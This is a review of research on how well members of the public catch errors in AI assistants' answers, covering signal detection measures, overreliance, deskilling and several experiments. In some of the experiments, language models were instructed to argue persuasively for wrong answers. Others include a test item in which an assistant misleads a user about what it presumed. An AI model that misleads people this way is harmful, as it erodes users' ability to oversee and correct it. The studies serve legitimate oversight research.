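# Measuring how well the public catches AI errors, and what this means for oversight

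## What catching an AI error involves, and why it might be measured across a population

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor what AI systems produce and step in when something goes wrong. Major laws and guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act, call for it. Discussions of oversight usually involve an appointed supervisor, such as a clinician who approves an algorithm's diagnosis, but much AI output reaches people without such a check. When a member of the public puts a question to an assistant built on a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns in very large bodies of writing, that person is often the only one who could notice a mistake in the answer. Researchers in psychology, testing and AI governance have begun to ask how well ordinary readers catch these mistakes, whether this ability can be measured across a population,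 and whether relying on AI weakens it.

The hardest case is the confident error, a wrong output that the system presents with no sign of doubt. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay Stein wrote with three AI products, describes an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause would hold up in court. The assistant gives a confident explanation that cites legal precedents, above a small notice that the tool can make mistakes. The worker skims the explanation and sends an email that relies on it. Suppose the answer is wrong because no court would enforce the clause, and one of the precedents does not exist. To stop the error and protect the next person who asks, the worker has to notice that something may be wrong, check it, reject the answer, and tell someone who can act.

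### Four steps, and where each one fails

People have to notice an error without being prompted. Stein describes two ways they fail to. In the first, a worker who doesn't know what a sound legal answer looks like can't tell a strong one from a weak one, and judges by fluency and structure instead. In the second, nothing feels wrong, so the worker never begins to review. Language models make both failures more likely, since they present an invented precedent in the same format as a real one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also points to models' use of citations and assertive phrasing, which readers associate with experts, and adds that people take a plain statement without a "maybe" in it as a confident one.

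Checking takes time, a source other than the assistant, and enough knowledge to understand that source. Stein grants that skipping it is often efficient, since verifying an answer can easily take longer than generating it. But these demands do not explain every failure. In a case that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. They had the training to check, and looking up six case names takes little time. Someone who sees only the brief cannot tell whether the lawyers never doubted the citations or doubted them and did not check, although the two call for different remedies. A check can also stop too early, as when our office worker looks up one precedent, finds that it exists, and trusts the rest.

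People don't automatically reject an error once they have contrary evidence. Stein refers to clinical studies in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to incorrect ones after consulting a decision-support system, and to pilots who followed false cockpit alerts while their instruments contradicted the alerts. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. People can also reject only part of a long text, so the worker may delete the invented precedent but keep the conclusion that rested on it.

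If the worker gets this far and rewrites the email, the company has avoided one mistake. But a colleague may put the same clause to the same assistant the next day, and other firms may be using it too. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when many organisations deploy the same system, its weaknesses can cause failures in all of them. Correcting one email doesn't prevent those failures. The worker also needs to know whom to tell, perhaps the firm's lawyer or the assistant's developer, and whoever is told needs both the power to change something and a reason to believe the report.

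An error leads to a useful report only if every one of these steps succeeds, so modest failure rates compound. A worker who managed each of the four steps seven times in ten would carry only about one error in four through to the end (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The usual measure, the catch rate, is the share of wrong outputs that a person identifies as wrong, and it doesn't include whether they tell anyone else.

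### Why general distrust is not skill

A worker could catch every false precedent by rejecting everything the assistant produces, but that would not help in deciding which answers to use. A test of how well people check therefore needs right outputs as well as wrong ones. It has four possible results, because a person can accept or reject either kind.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
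|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Miss | Catch |
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |

The catch rate is the number of catches divided by the number of wrong outputs. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of right outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, turns this pair of rates into two other quantities. It assumes that every statement gives the reader some impression of wrongness, that these impressions follow one bell curve for wrong statements and another of equal spread for right ones, and that the reader objects whenever the impression passes a certain line. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Peh,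 Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI use, apply the standard formulas to the checking of AI output:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A lower c means that a person objects more often, whether or not the objections are correct. Someone who rejects nine statements in ten without reading them can expect a catch rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 90%, and a d′ of zero.

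Now give two readers the same 20 statements from an assistant, 8 of them wrong.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements caught, of 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Correct statements rejected, of 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 25% | 66.7% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.32 − (−0.67) = 0.99 | 1.15 − 0.43 = 0.72 |
| Criterion, c | 0.18 | −0.79 |

Reader B catches more errors and discriminates worse. A colleague who received B's 15 objections would find that 8 of them concerned correct statements, whereas 5 of A's 8 objections hold up. A test that counted only catches would put B first; in the words of Peh and colleagues, it "rewards suspicion". (Twenty statements are far too few to rank real people. And had B caught all 8 errors the formula would have broken down, because z(1) is infinite. The usual repair is to add one half to each count and one to each total, which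 puts A at about 0.90 and B at 0.57.)

The small notice under the assistant's answer is an example. It may make readers warier, which lowers c, but it appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help them tell which answers to doubt.

B's readiness to object need not be a fault, though. Where a reader should draw the line depends on how common errors are and on what is at stake. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule, which in words says that a reader should object only when the impression of wrongness is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong statement as from a right one, with

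β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (stakes on a right statement ÷ stakes on a wrong one)

The stakes on a right statement are the benefit of leaving it alone plus the harm of a false alarm. The stakes on a wrong statement are the benefit of a catch plus the harm of a miss. With 12 right statements, 8 wrong ones and equal stakes, β* is 1.5. B's actual line is about 0.57, which would make sense if the stakes on a wrong statement were between two and three times those on a right one. That line seems about right or even lax for a drug dose, but absurd for a lunch recommendation. If an assistant is right 19 times in 20 and the stakes are equal, β* rises to 19, and a sensible reader lets most faint doubts pass. So people who object less as AI improves have not necessarily become worse at telling right statements from wrong ones.

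How often the reader faces a wrong answer depends a good deal on the model. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tests current models' factual knowledge with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 open-answer questions according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions it did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. In effect, the rate measures how often the model guesses when it does not know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) records that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's October models had much lower rates, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. However, Google was offering Carbon only to selected users at its launch,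 according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. A model that answers 65 of 100 questions correctly would give wrong answers to about 21 of the other 35 at a rate of 59%, and to one or two at a rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis has also removed questions that had become too easy for models, so errors in everyday use are presumably rarer than either figure. The rate also doesn't account for how wrong answers were worded, and some guesses may have been hedged. Still, a model can know more than most others and guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but it gave wrong answers to more than half of the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot as systems improve, because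 both the errors and the outputs around them will become more convincing.

### Reliance, and what the aid leaves behind

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues, who review research on overreliance across several fields, stress that it is a behavior rather than a feeling. A programmer who accepts insecure code from an assistant has overrelied on it, regardless of their expertise or their general opinion of the assistant. Trust makes overreliance more likely, but so do a heavy workload and a wish to save time. The opposite failure, underreliance, means rejecting outputs that are right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, so the catch rate alone is not enough to establish it.

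People can also accept a wrong answer without relying on the AI. If the office worker already believed that the clause was enforceable, they would have sent the same email without the AI. Some experimenters deal with this by asking people for their own answer first and then counting how often they switch to the AI's. The fourfold table also needs an agreed right answer, which may not exist for advice about a career or a relationship. For such advice, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at how things turned out for the user, days or weeks later if necessary.

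Overreliance happens on a single occasion, while deskilling is a gradual loss of unaided ability that comes from working with an aid. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe overdependence, a pattern in which people hand over tasks they could do themselves, which can develop without any errors if the AI happens to be right. They concede that some deskilling hardly matters. Calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, but calculators are reliable, the skill is well defined and the stakes are usually low. They worry that language models could cause broader losses, including in critical reasoning and judgement, in areas where the models are not yet dependable. A person whose reasoning had weakened would then be worse at evaluating any information, including the model's answers. Only studies that test people without the AI can show whether this happens.

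Such studies depend on a distinction that Salomon and colleagues drew in 1991 and that Peh and colleagues use in designing their test. Effects *with* a technology are changes in what people achieve while using it, and effects *of* a technology are changes in what they can do afterwards without it. The office worker may write better emails about contracts with the assistant than without, but after a year be worse at reading a clause alone. Error-catching doesn't fit neatly into either category, because people do it while using the AI but have to draw on knowledge that did not come from the AI. Stein imagines a hiring manager who lets an assistant summarise and rank hundreds of applications. The manager reads fewer of them, grows less sure what a strong candidate looks like, and so becomes less able to spot an invented detail in a summary.

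A falling catch rate can therefore have different causes. People who have seen an assistant succeed many times look less closely, though they might still find the error if asked to look. Stein, borrowing a term from earlier research, calls this learned carelessness. Others have lost the underlying skill and will not find the error however hard they look. Some will have reasonably adjusted to an assistant that is seldom wrong.

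### Discernment as something a society holds in common

Xie and Cullen (2025) argue in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that oversight has to work as a "distributed social capacity" because nobody can directly supervise every algorithmic decision. People in different roles, without identical expertise, would share enough discernment to recognise when an outcome needs scrutiny or a system has gone beyond reasonable limits. Xie and Cullen contend that current regulation assumes people already have this discernment and offers no way to develop it. They want education to develop it, from general schooling through professional training to courses for adults. They expect it to stay useful from one generation of technology to the next, while technical safeguards need constant revision.

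On this view, discernment is much like a resource that people can draw on, run down or renew. If this is right, its level could fall for years without any single incident to reveal the decline, which is a reason to measure it repeatedly across the population, as governments do with literacy. Individuals would also tend to supply too little of it, because an office worker who skips a check keeps all of the time saved, while some of the harm falls on colleagues and customers who would have benefited from a report. And a regulator who counts warning notices and alert users among a product's safeguards would need to know how many users actually catch its errors, which the presence of a notice does not show.

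Xie and Cullen offer a theory and leave empirical testing to later work. They have no data on how discernment is spread across the population, whether it is shrinking, or how much a course would improve it. They also give no figures for their claim that education costs less than continual auditing. Their idea of discernment includes ethical judgement and restraint of the harmful demands people make of AI, so a measure of error-catching would cover only part of it.

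The most doubtful assumption is that the public's ability to catch AI errors is a single resource. A worker who would spot an unenforceable clause in a contract may well miss a wrong drug dose. If catching errors depends mostly on knowing the subject, a society's discernment differs from subject to subject, and a national average would hide the subjects where it is low. The "shared foundation" that Xie and Cullen describe requires something that carries over between subjects, perhaps a habit of looking up sources or a sense of when an answer is too neat. Researchers could test for it by giving the same people right and wrong AI outputs from several fields and checking whether those who are good at telling them apart in one field are also good at it in the others.

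## Experiments in which people are asked to check AI answers

The simplest way to measure error-catching is to give people a set of AI answers, tell them that some are wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they find. Participants know that their job is to check, so they don't have to realize on their own that an answer may be wrong. They usually also have enough time, and often a source to check against. The results show how well people catch errors when they are alert.

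### What an explanation does to the catch rate

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested 162 members of the American public recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants judged short answers that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it had found. The model had made no mistakes, so the researchers had it write plausible false answers too, and about 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. One group of 54 could open the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third read an explanation the model had written to justify the answer, but the instructions described this explanation as a check by a different AI.

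The groups were about equally accurate overall, but they accepted very different shares of the answers. Average accuracy and average acceptance together give each group's approximate catch rate and false-alarm rate. With 30% of answers wrong, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2 × catch rate − 1). The group with explanations had an accuracy of 80.8% and an acceptance rate of 86.5%, a difference of −0.057, which gives a catch rate of about 41%.

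| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (derived) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False-alarm rate (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (derived) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion, c (derived) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.16 |

People who read the AI's explanation missed about six in ten errors. People given the article missed about one in four, but they took 46 seconds for a correct judgement, compared with 25 for the explanation group. The two groups were almost equally able to tell true answers from false ones (sensitivity), so most of the explanation group's extra misses came from accepting answers more readily. The results may overstate how well people catch errors using explanations, because the model sometimes wrote that a false answer was false, and participants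 then only had to believe it.

Other experiments have had similar results. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) had already found that people overestimated how likely models' answers were to be right, and that the models' standard explanations did not help them judge whether an answer was right. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. When the tool was right, the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13%. But a persuasive explanation made them more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. This effect was much weaker among people with clinical training, which suggests that knowing the subject gives some protection.

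### Similar accuracy, fewer catches

A loss of this kind also appeared in a much larger experiment. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Nine people judged each item, three without help and three with each of two kinds of AI assistance. Some items asked whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, some asked whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, and others tested reasoning or knowledge of different cultures. Raters answered the questions themselves rather than grading a finished AI answer. The researchers then compared the most common answer among the three raters, the "committee" answer, with the answer a model gave working alone.

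Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, but often on different ones. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of all items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. The correlation between the committees' errors and a model's was 0.41, where 0 means that two sources err independently and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 0.60. On seven of the eight datasets, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate than the committees overall. In practice nobody knows in advance which source to believe, and the rules that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing did no better on average than the better source alone.

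To see how assistance affected accuracy, the researchers split the items by whether the model alone had answered them correctly. A committee's accuracy on the items the model got wrong serves as its catch rate. This is slightly stricter than an ordinary catch rate, because raters who avoid the model's mistake but make a different one get no credit. The committee's error rate on the items the model got right is a kind of false-alarm rate.

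In one form of help, Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the lists and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on the model's errors, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the lists (measured against Sonnet) and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks (measured against Gemini). Scaled to 1,000 items, the committees' correct answers are roughly as follows.

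| Committee right on | Unaided, against Sonnet | With lists from Sonnet | Unaided, against Gemini | With subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the model got wrong | 127 of 347 | 71 of 347 | 132 of 366 | 80 of 366 |
| Items the model got right | 498 of 653 | 546 of 653 | 493 of 634 | 565 of 634 |
| All 1,000 items | 625 | 617 | 625 | 645 |

With the lists, raters corrected 56 fewer of Sonnet's errors and agreed with 48 more of its correct answers, so the total changed by only 8. The average hides the loss because it weights the two kinds of item by how common they are:

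committee accuracy = (share model got right × accuracy on those) + (share model got wrong × accuracy on those)

Sonnet was right almost twice as often as it was wrong, so a one-point gain in people's accuracy on its correct answers offset a loss of nearly two points on its errors. With a model that is right 19 times in 20, a one-point gain would offset a 19-point loss. The more accurate the model, the less people's overall accuracy shows whether they still catch its errors.

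If we treat these figures as catches and false alarms, d′ was about 0.38 without help and 0.15 with the lists, but roughly 0.4 both with and without the subtasks. The subtasks seem mainly to have made raters more willing to agree with the model, much as the explanations did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The lists also made raters worse at telling the model's errors from its correct answers. Some of that decline may come from the factual questions, where Sonnet could search the web when it worked alone but not when it wrote the lists.

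Committees with either aid were also worse at recognising unsafe plans. When a detailed plan for a household robot was unsafe, unaided committees judged it correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those with the lists and 84.9% for those with the subtasks. The aided committees were better at approving safe plans.

The lists often contained the right answer, but raters passed it over. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Among raters who picked something from the list, only 11% chose the right candidate on the deception items, and 16% did on items about which of two replies a user had preferred. Raters could not see Sonnet's ranking, so presumably they found its rationale for the wrong answer more convincing, or people tend to make the same mistake. In one deception item, an assistant told a user which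 statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group, presuming that the user was male, and then said it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Two of the three who had the list did not, although one of the rationales they saw mentioned the presumption.

The assistance may not have caused all of these differences. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so they call the comparisons observational. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgements of robot tasks, compared with 21 who had the lists and 43 who had the subtasks, and a few unusually careful raters could account for much of that 89.7%. The lists always came from Sonnet and the subtasks from Gemini, so we can't tell whether the method or the model caused the difference between them. The researchers also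 defined errors by what each model answered when working alone, which was not always what raters saw, so a lower score on those items doesn't exactly measure how often people followed bad advice.

The 36.7% figure is also not an estimate of how many AI errors the public would catch. The raters came from Prolific's pool of people who do AI tasks for pay, and the researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. For 800 of the items, the answer counted as correct was the reply that an earlier participant had preferred. Still, the drop was about the same size with two methods and two models, and Irons and colleagues, who did assign people at random, found a larger drop.

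### Evidence without a verdict

Not all assistance has this drawback. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate, with web searches allowed. Individuals without AI help were right on 75.1% of 1,918 sentences, while the researchers' own AI fact-checker was right on 87.7%. The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the 280 sentences on which its confidence was lowest and its accuracy was only 60.5%.

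One group saw only the search results and the passages the fact-checker had selected. On sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when it was right, but did worse than unaided people when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out, and the full output did not reliably improve accuracy overall.

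This fits the result of Irons and colleagues, whose participants caught about twice as many errors with paragraphs from the article as with an explanation. Readers given passages have to draw their own conclusions. But passages can also lack information readers need, which may be why the group with paragraphs rejected more correct answers than the group with the full article. The benefit of evidence may also depend on the raters' skill. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of raters again later, unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7% with practice, and the passages no longer helped.

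### Checking a model that is usually right

Outside experiments, people have normally read an AI answer before they check it, and they may believe that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, designed two studies to resemble that situation. They told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, chosen so that few participants would know the answers beforehand.

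In the first study, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered four questions each. They made a guess, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whatever they liked, and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers had already asked the model the same questions and chose each person's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by adopting the answers the model had given the researchers.

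Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. This catch rate overstates their skill. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, participants chose the right option by accident, already knew the answer, asked an outside source, or learned nothing useful from the conversation. The remaining 40, about one in five of all participants, had drawn contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together by probing it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model whose false beliefs are consistent with one another.

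Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both options before they questioned it. They did no better than the others overall. They did do better on the question the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Telling some participants about a possible bonus for good questioning made no measurable difference.

To test whether people do better with more time and outside sources, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers for their second study. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question. For every question, they read an answer by GPT-4, again right three times in four, and then researched the matter online for about 20 minutes without using AI, which would come to about 16 hours per person. Half of them also received a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4. Those with the list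 were right on 73% of the questions and those without it on 74%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers. Their confidence rose even when the answers were wrong, though less than when they were right. This happened even in a later group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true claims, and participants may have grown more confident each time they confirmed one. The questions were also very hard for non-experts, and experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested research questions would steer a non-expert in a useful direction, so difficulty may explain some of the failures better than bias does.

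Results from a small extra group suggest that difficulty may not fully explain the scores. Ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they averaged 73% too. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. Scores in the main groups were bunched much more closely around 74%. Perhaps seeing the AI's answers pulled everyone's scores towards the AI's own accuracy, raising those of weak researchers and lowering those of strong ones. The extra group was too small to establish this, and its members weren't randomly assigned, but testing it with a larger group would be cheap.

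### From the experiment to everyday use

People presumably catch fewer errors when nobody has told them to look. The published rates also exclude some participants who were told to look but did not. Irons and colleagues discarded responses when participants had not opened the article, or had opened too few of the paragraphs or explanations. Their 74% catch rate therefore describes people who had the source in front of them. Someone who gets an answer from an assistant at work may never open its source.

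Everyday users sometimes know more about the subject of their question than these participants did. Irons and colleagues chose articles whose details would be unfamiliar, and Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few people know. A person who asks about their own lease or town may spot an error that a stranger would miss. But people often ask an assistant about things they don't know, which puts them in much the same position as the participants.

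Long experience with an assistant may not make up for this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an adviser. Some participants had a language model instructed to always argue for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each question, they came to trust the accurate model far more, following it 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate model persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Students in the first two experiments had read a warning that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

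The setting made it hard for the students to catch errors. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and the students' initial answers were no better than chance, so they had little knowledge with which to challenge its arguments. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions, but everyday users often get no feedback either, or get it months later, when it is hard to tell whether the assistant's advice caused the problem. For example, an office worker won't find out that the assistant was wrong about a contract clause if the clause never reaches a court.

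Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they probably are in ordinary use. In the experiments by Irons, Recchia, Shi and their colleagues, between 25% and about 35% of the AI's answers were wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data miss a larger share of their targets when targets are rare, and raise more false alarms when targets are common. Someone who catches 74% of errors when three answers in ten are wrong would probably catch a smaller share if three in a hundred were wrong, even with the same instructions and article open. The catch rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday use. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment should carry over better, since each group saw about the same share of errors. If an AI's explanation nearly halves the catch rate of people who are looking for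 errors, there is little reason to expect it to help people who aren't looking for them.

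## Experiments in which errors appear without warning

When people use an AI assistant to plan a trip or finish a report, nobody tells them that some of its output is wrong. Researchers have imitated this in several experiments by giving participants a task to do with an AI's help, planting errors in the AI's output, and examining what the participants hand in. These studies are closer to ordinary use than those with raters who are watching for errors, though the errors are still planted.

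### Why unprompted doubt is rare

When people aren't told to check an answer for errors, something else has to make them doubt it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on people who use chatbots to get something done, and point out that in cooperative conversation people seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something triggers the question. The trigger may be something in the answer, such as an implausible figure or a contradiction, or the reader's knowledge that a certain kind of content, such as a citation, often goes wrong. A fluent and plausible error gives readers little reason for doubt in the answer itself, and only people who have learned where AI systems tend to fail can draw on that knowledge.

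Researchers have rarely observed directly whether people doubt an AI's answer. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, six examined verification, and only two examined skepticism.

Interviews give some idea of why people don't doubt AI output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. Some did so on purpose, because they were in a hurry or the task didn't matter. One had checked the AI's work at first but stopped after it had done well for a while. Others noticed the lapse only later. One of them recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it", but many confident errors are never discovered.

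### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who doubt an answer and have none of their own can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people do this. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Some participants had access to the AI's advice and some did not, but all could decline to answer.

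In the first experiment, people without the AI withheld an answer on 36% of questions, while people who could consult it did so on 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded beforehand. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The last three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request. The table gives percentages of all questions, and the share of wrong answers is the remainder.

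| | Without AI: withheld / right / wrong | With AI: withheld / right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17 / 28 / 55 | 1 / 10 / 89 |
| Study 2, money | 21 / 33 / 46 | 2 / 17 / 81 |
| Study 3, no money | 32 / 28 / 40 | 2 / 11 / 87 |
| Study 3, money | 41 / 27 / 32 | 8 / 16 / 76 |
| Study 4, no money | 35 / 27 / 38 | 1 / 7 / 92 |
| Study 4, money | 39 / 27 / 34 | 7 / 14 / 79 |

Among Study 2 participants with no money at stake, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 34 percentage points. About 16 of those points came from questions that people would otherwise have left unanswered, and about 18 from questions they would have got right. Across the three studies, participants with no money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. But their confidence, which only Study 2 measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

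Putting money at stake helped a little. Participants who could lose money asked for advice less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3). Among participants with AI access, accuracy was five to seven percentage points higher for those who could lose money. In Studies 3 and 4 they also withheld more answers, though far fewer than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on withholding, but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

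The financial stakes didn't have a larger effect because a penalty makes people act on the doubt they already have, and these participants had very little. When gains and losses are equal, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above one half. Participants in Study 2 who had both the AI and money at stake put their confidence at 73.5, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. Based on the Study 3 figures, the average participant with AI access would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it.

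Study 4 also allows a rough estimate of the catch rate, because participants in its AI groups saw a wrong AI answer to every question. They avoided adopting it, by declining to answer or answering correctly, in 8% of cases without a financial incentive and 21% with one. The true rate may be higher, since some participants may have rejected the AI's answer and given a different wrong one.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in withheld answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Most had presumably used assistants that answer ordinary questions well, and could reasonably expect the same for questions about a film. When the researchers tried the questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one and were frequently right on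 the others. The experiments show that little doubt remains once a plausible answer is available. They don't show whether people withhold answers as rarely when the advice is usually good, or whether those who overrode it had looked the answer up elsewhere.

### Cognitive surrender

Experiments give a fairer picture of what people gain and lose by following an assistant when it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot,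 which hidden instructions made accurate on some questions and faulty on others.

Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was accurate, and 15 points lower when it was faulty. Shaw and Nave report a Cohen's h of 0.81 for the difference between the accurate and faulty conditions. Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions, and 0.81 is roughly the difference between 70% and 30%. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had erred. These averages include questions on which participants did not consult the chatbot, so the effect when they did was presumably larger.

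Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for a sum but keeps control of the problem. The accuracy figures alone don't separate the two very well, because a person who had decided, after some thought, that the chatbot was probably better at such puzzles would produce the same pattern. The individual differences fit their account better, since people followed the AI more if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

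Surrender can also raise accuracy overall. If the chatbot is right on a share q of the questions, the average change in accuracy is

25q − 15(1 − q) percentage points,

which is positive whenever q is above 37.5%. This assumes that people would treat a better or worse chatbot in the same way, but it explains why someone might keep a habit that makes them bad at catching errors. They do better on the whole, and nothing tells them which of their answers were wrong.

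Time pressure in the second experiment did not remove the pattern. In the third, participants were paid for each right answer and received feedback after each question, which may have weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

### Learning that an assistant is wrong

Feedback mattered more in the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, where some participants faced an assistant that argued for the wrong answer every time. In the first, 123 psychology undergraduates learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the first question, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 56% of the students who disagreed with it. Its repeated errors made students warier, and by the fourth question it persuaded 35%. But the rate rose to 61% on a fifth question, which was chosen because the student had been least sure of it.

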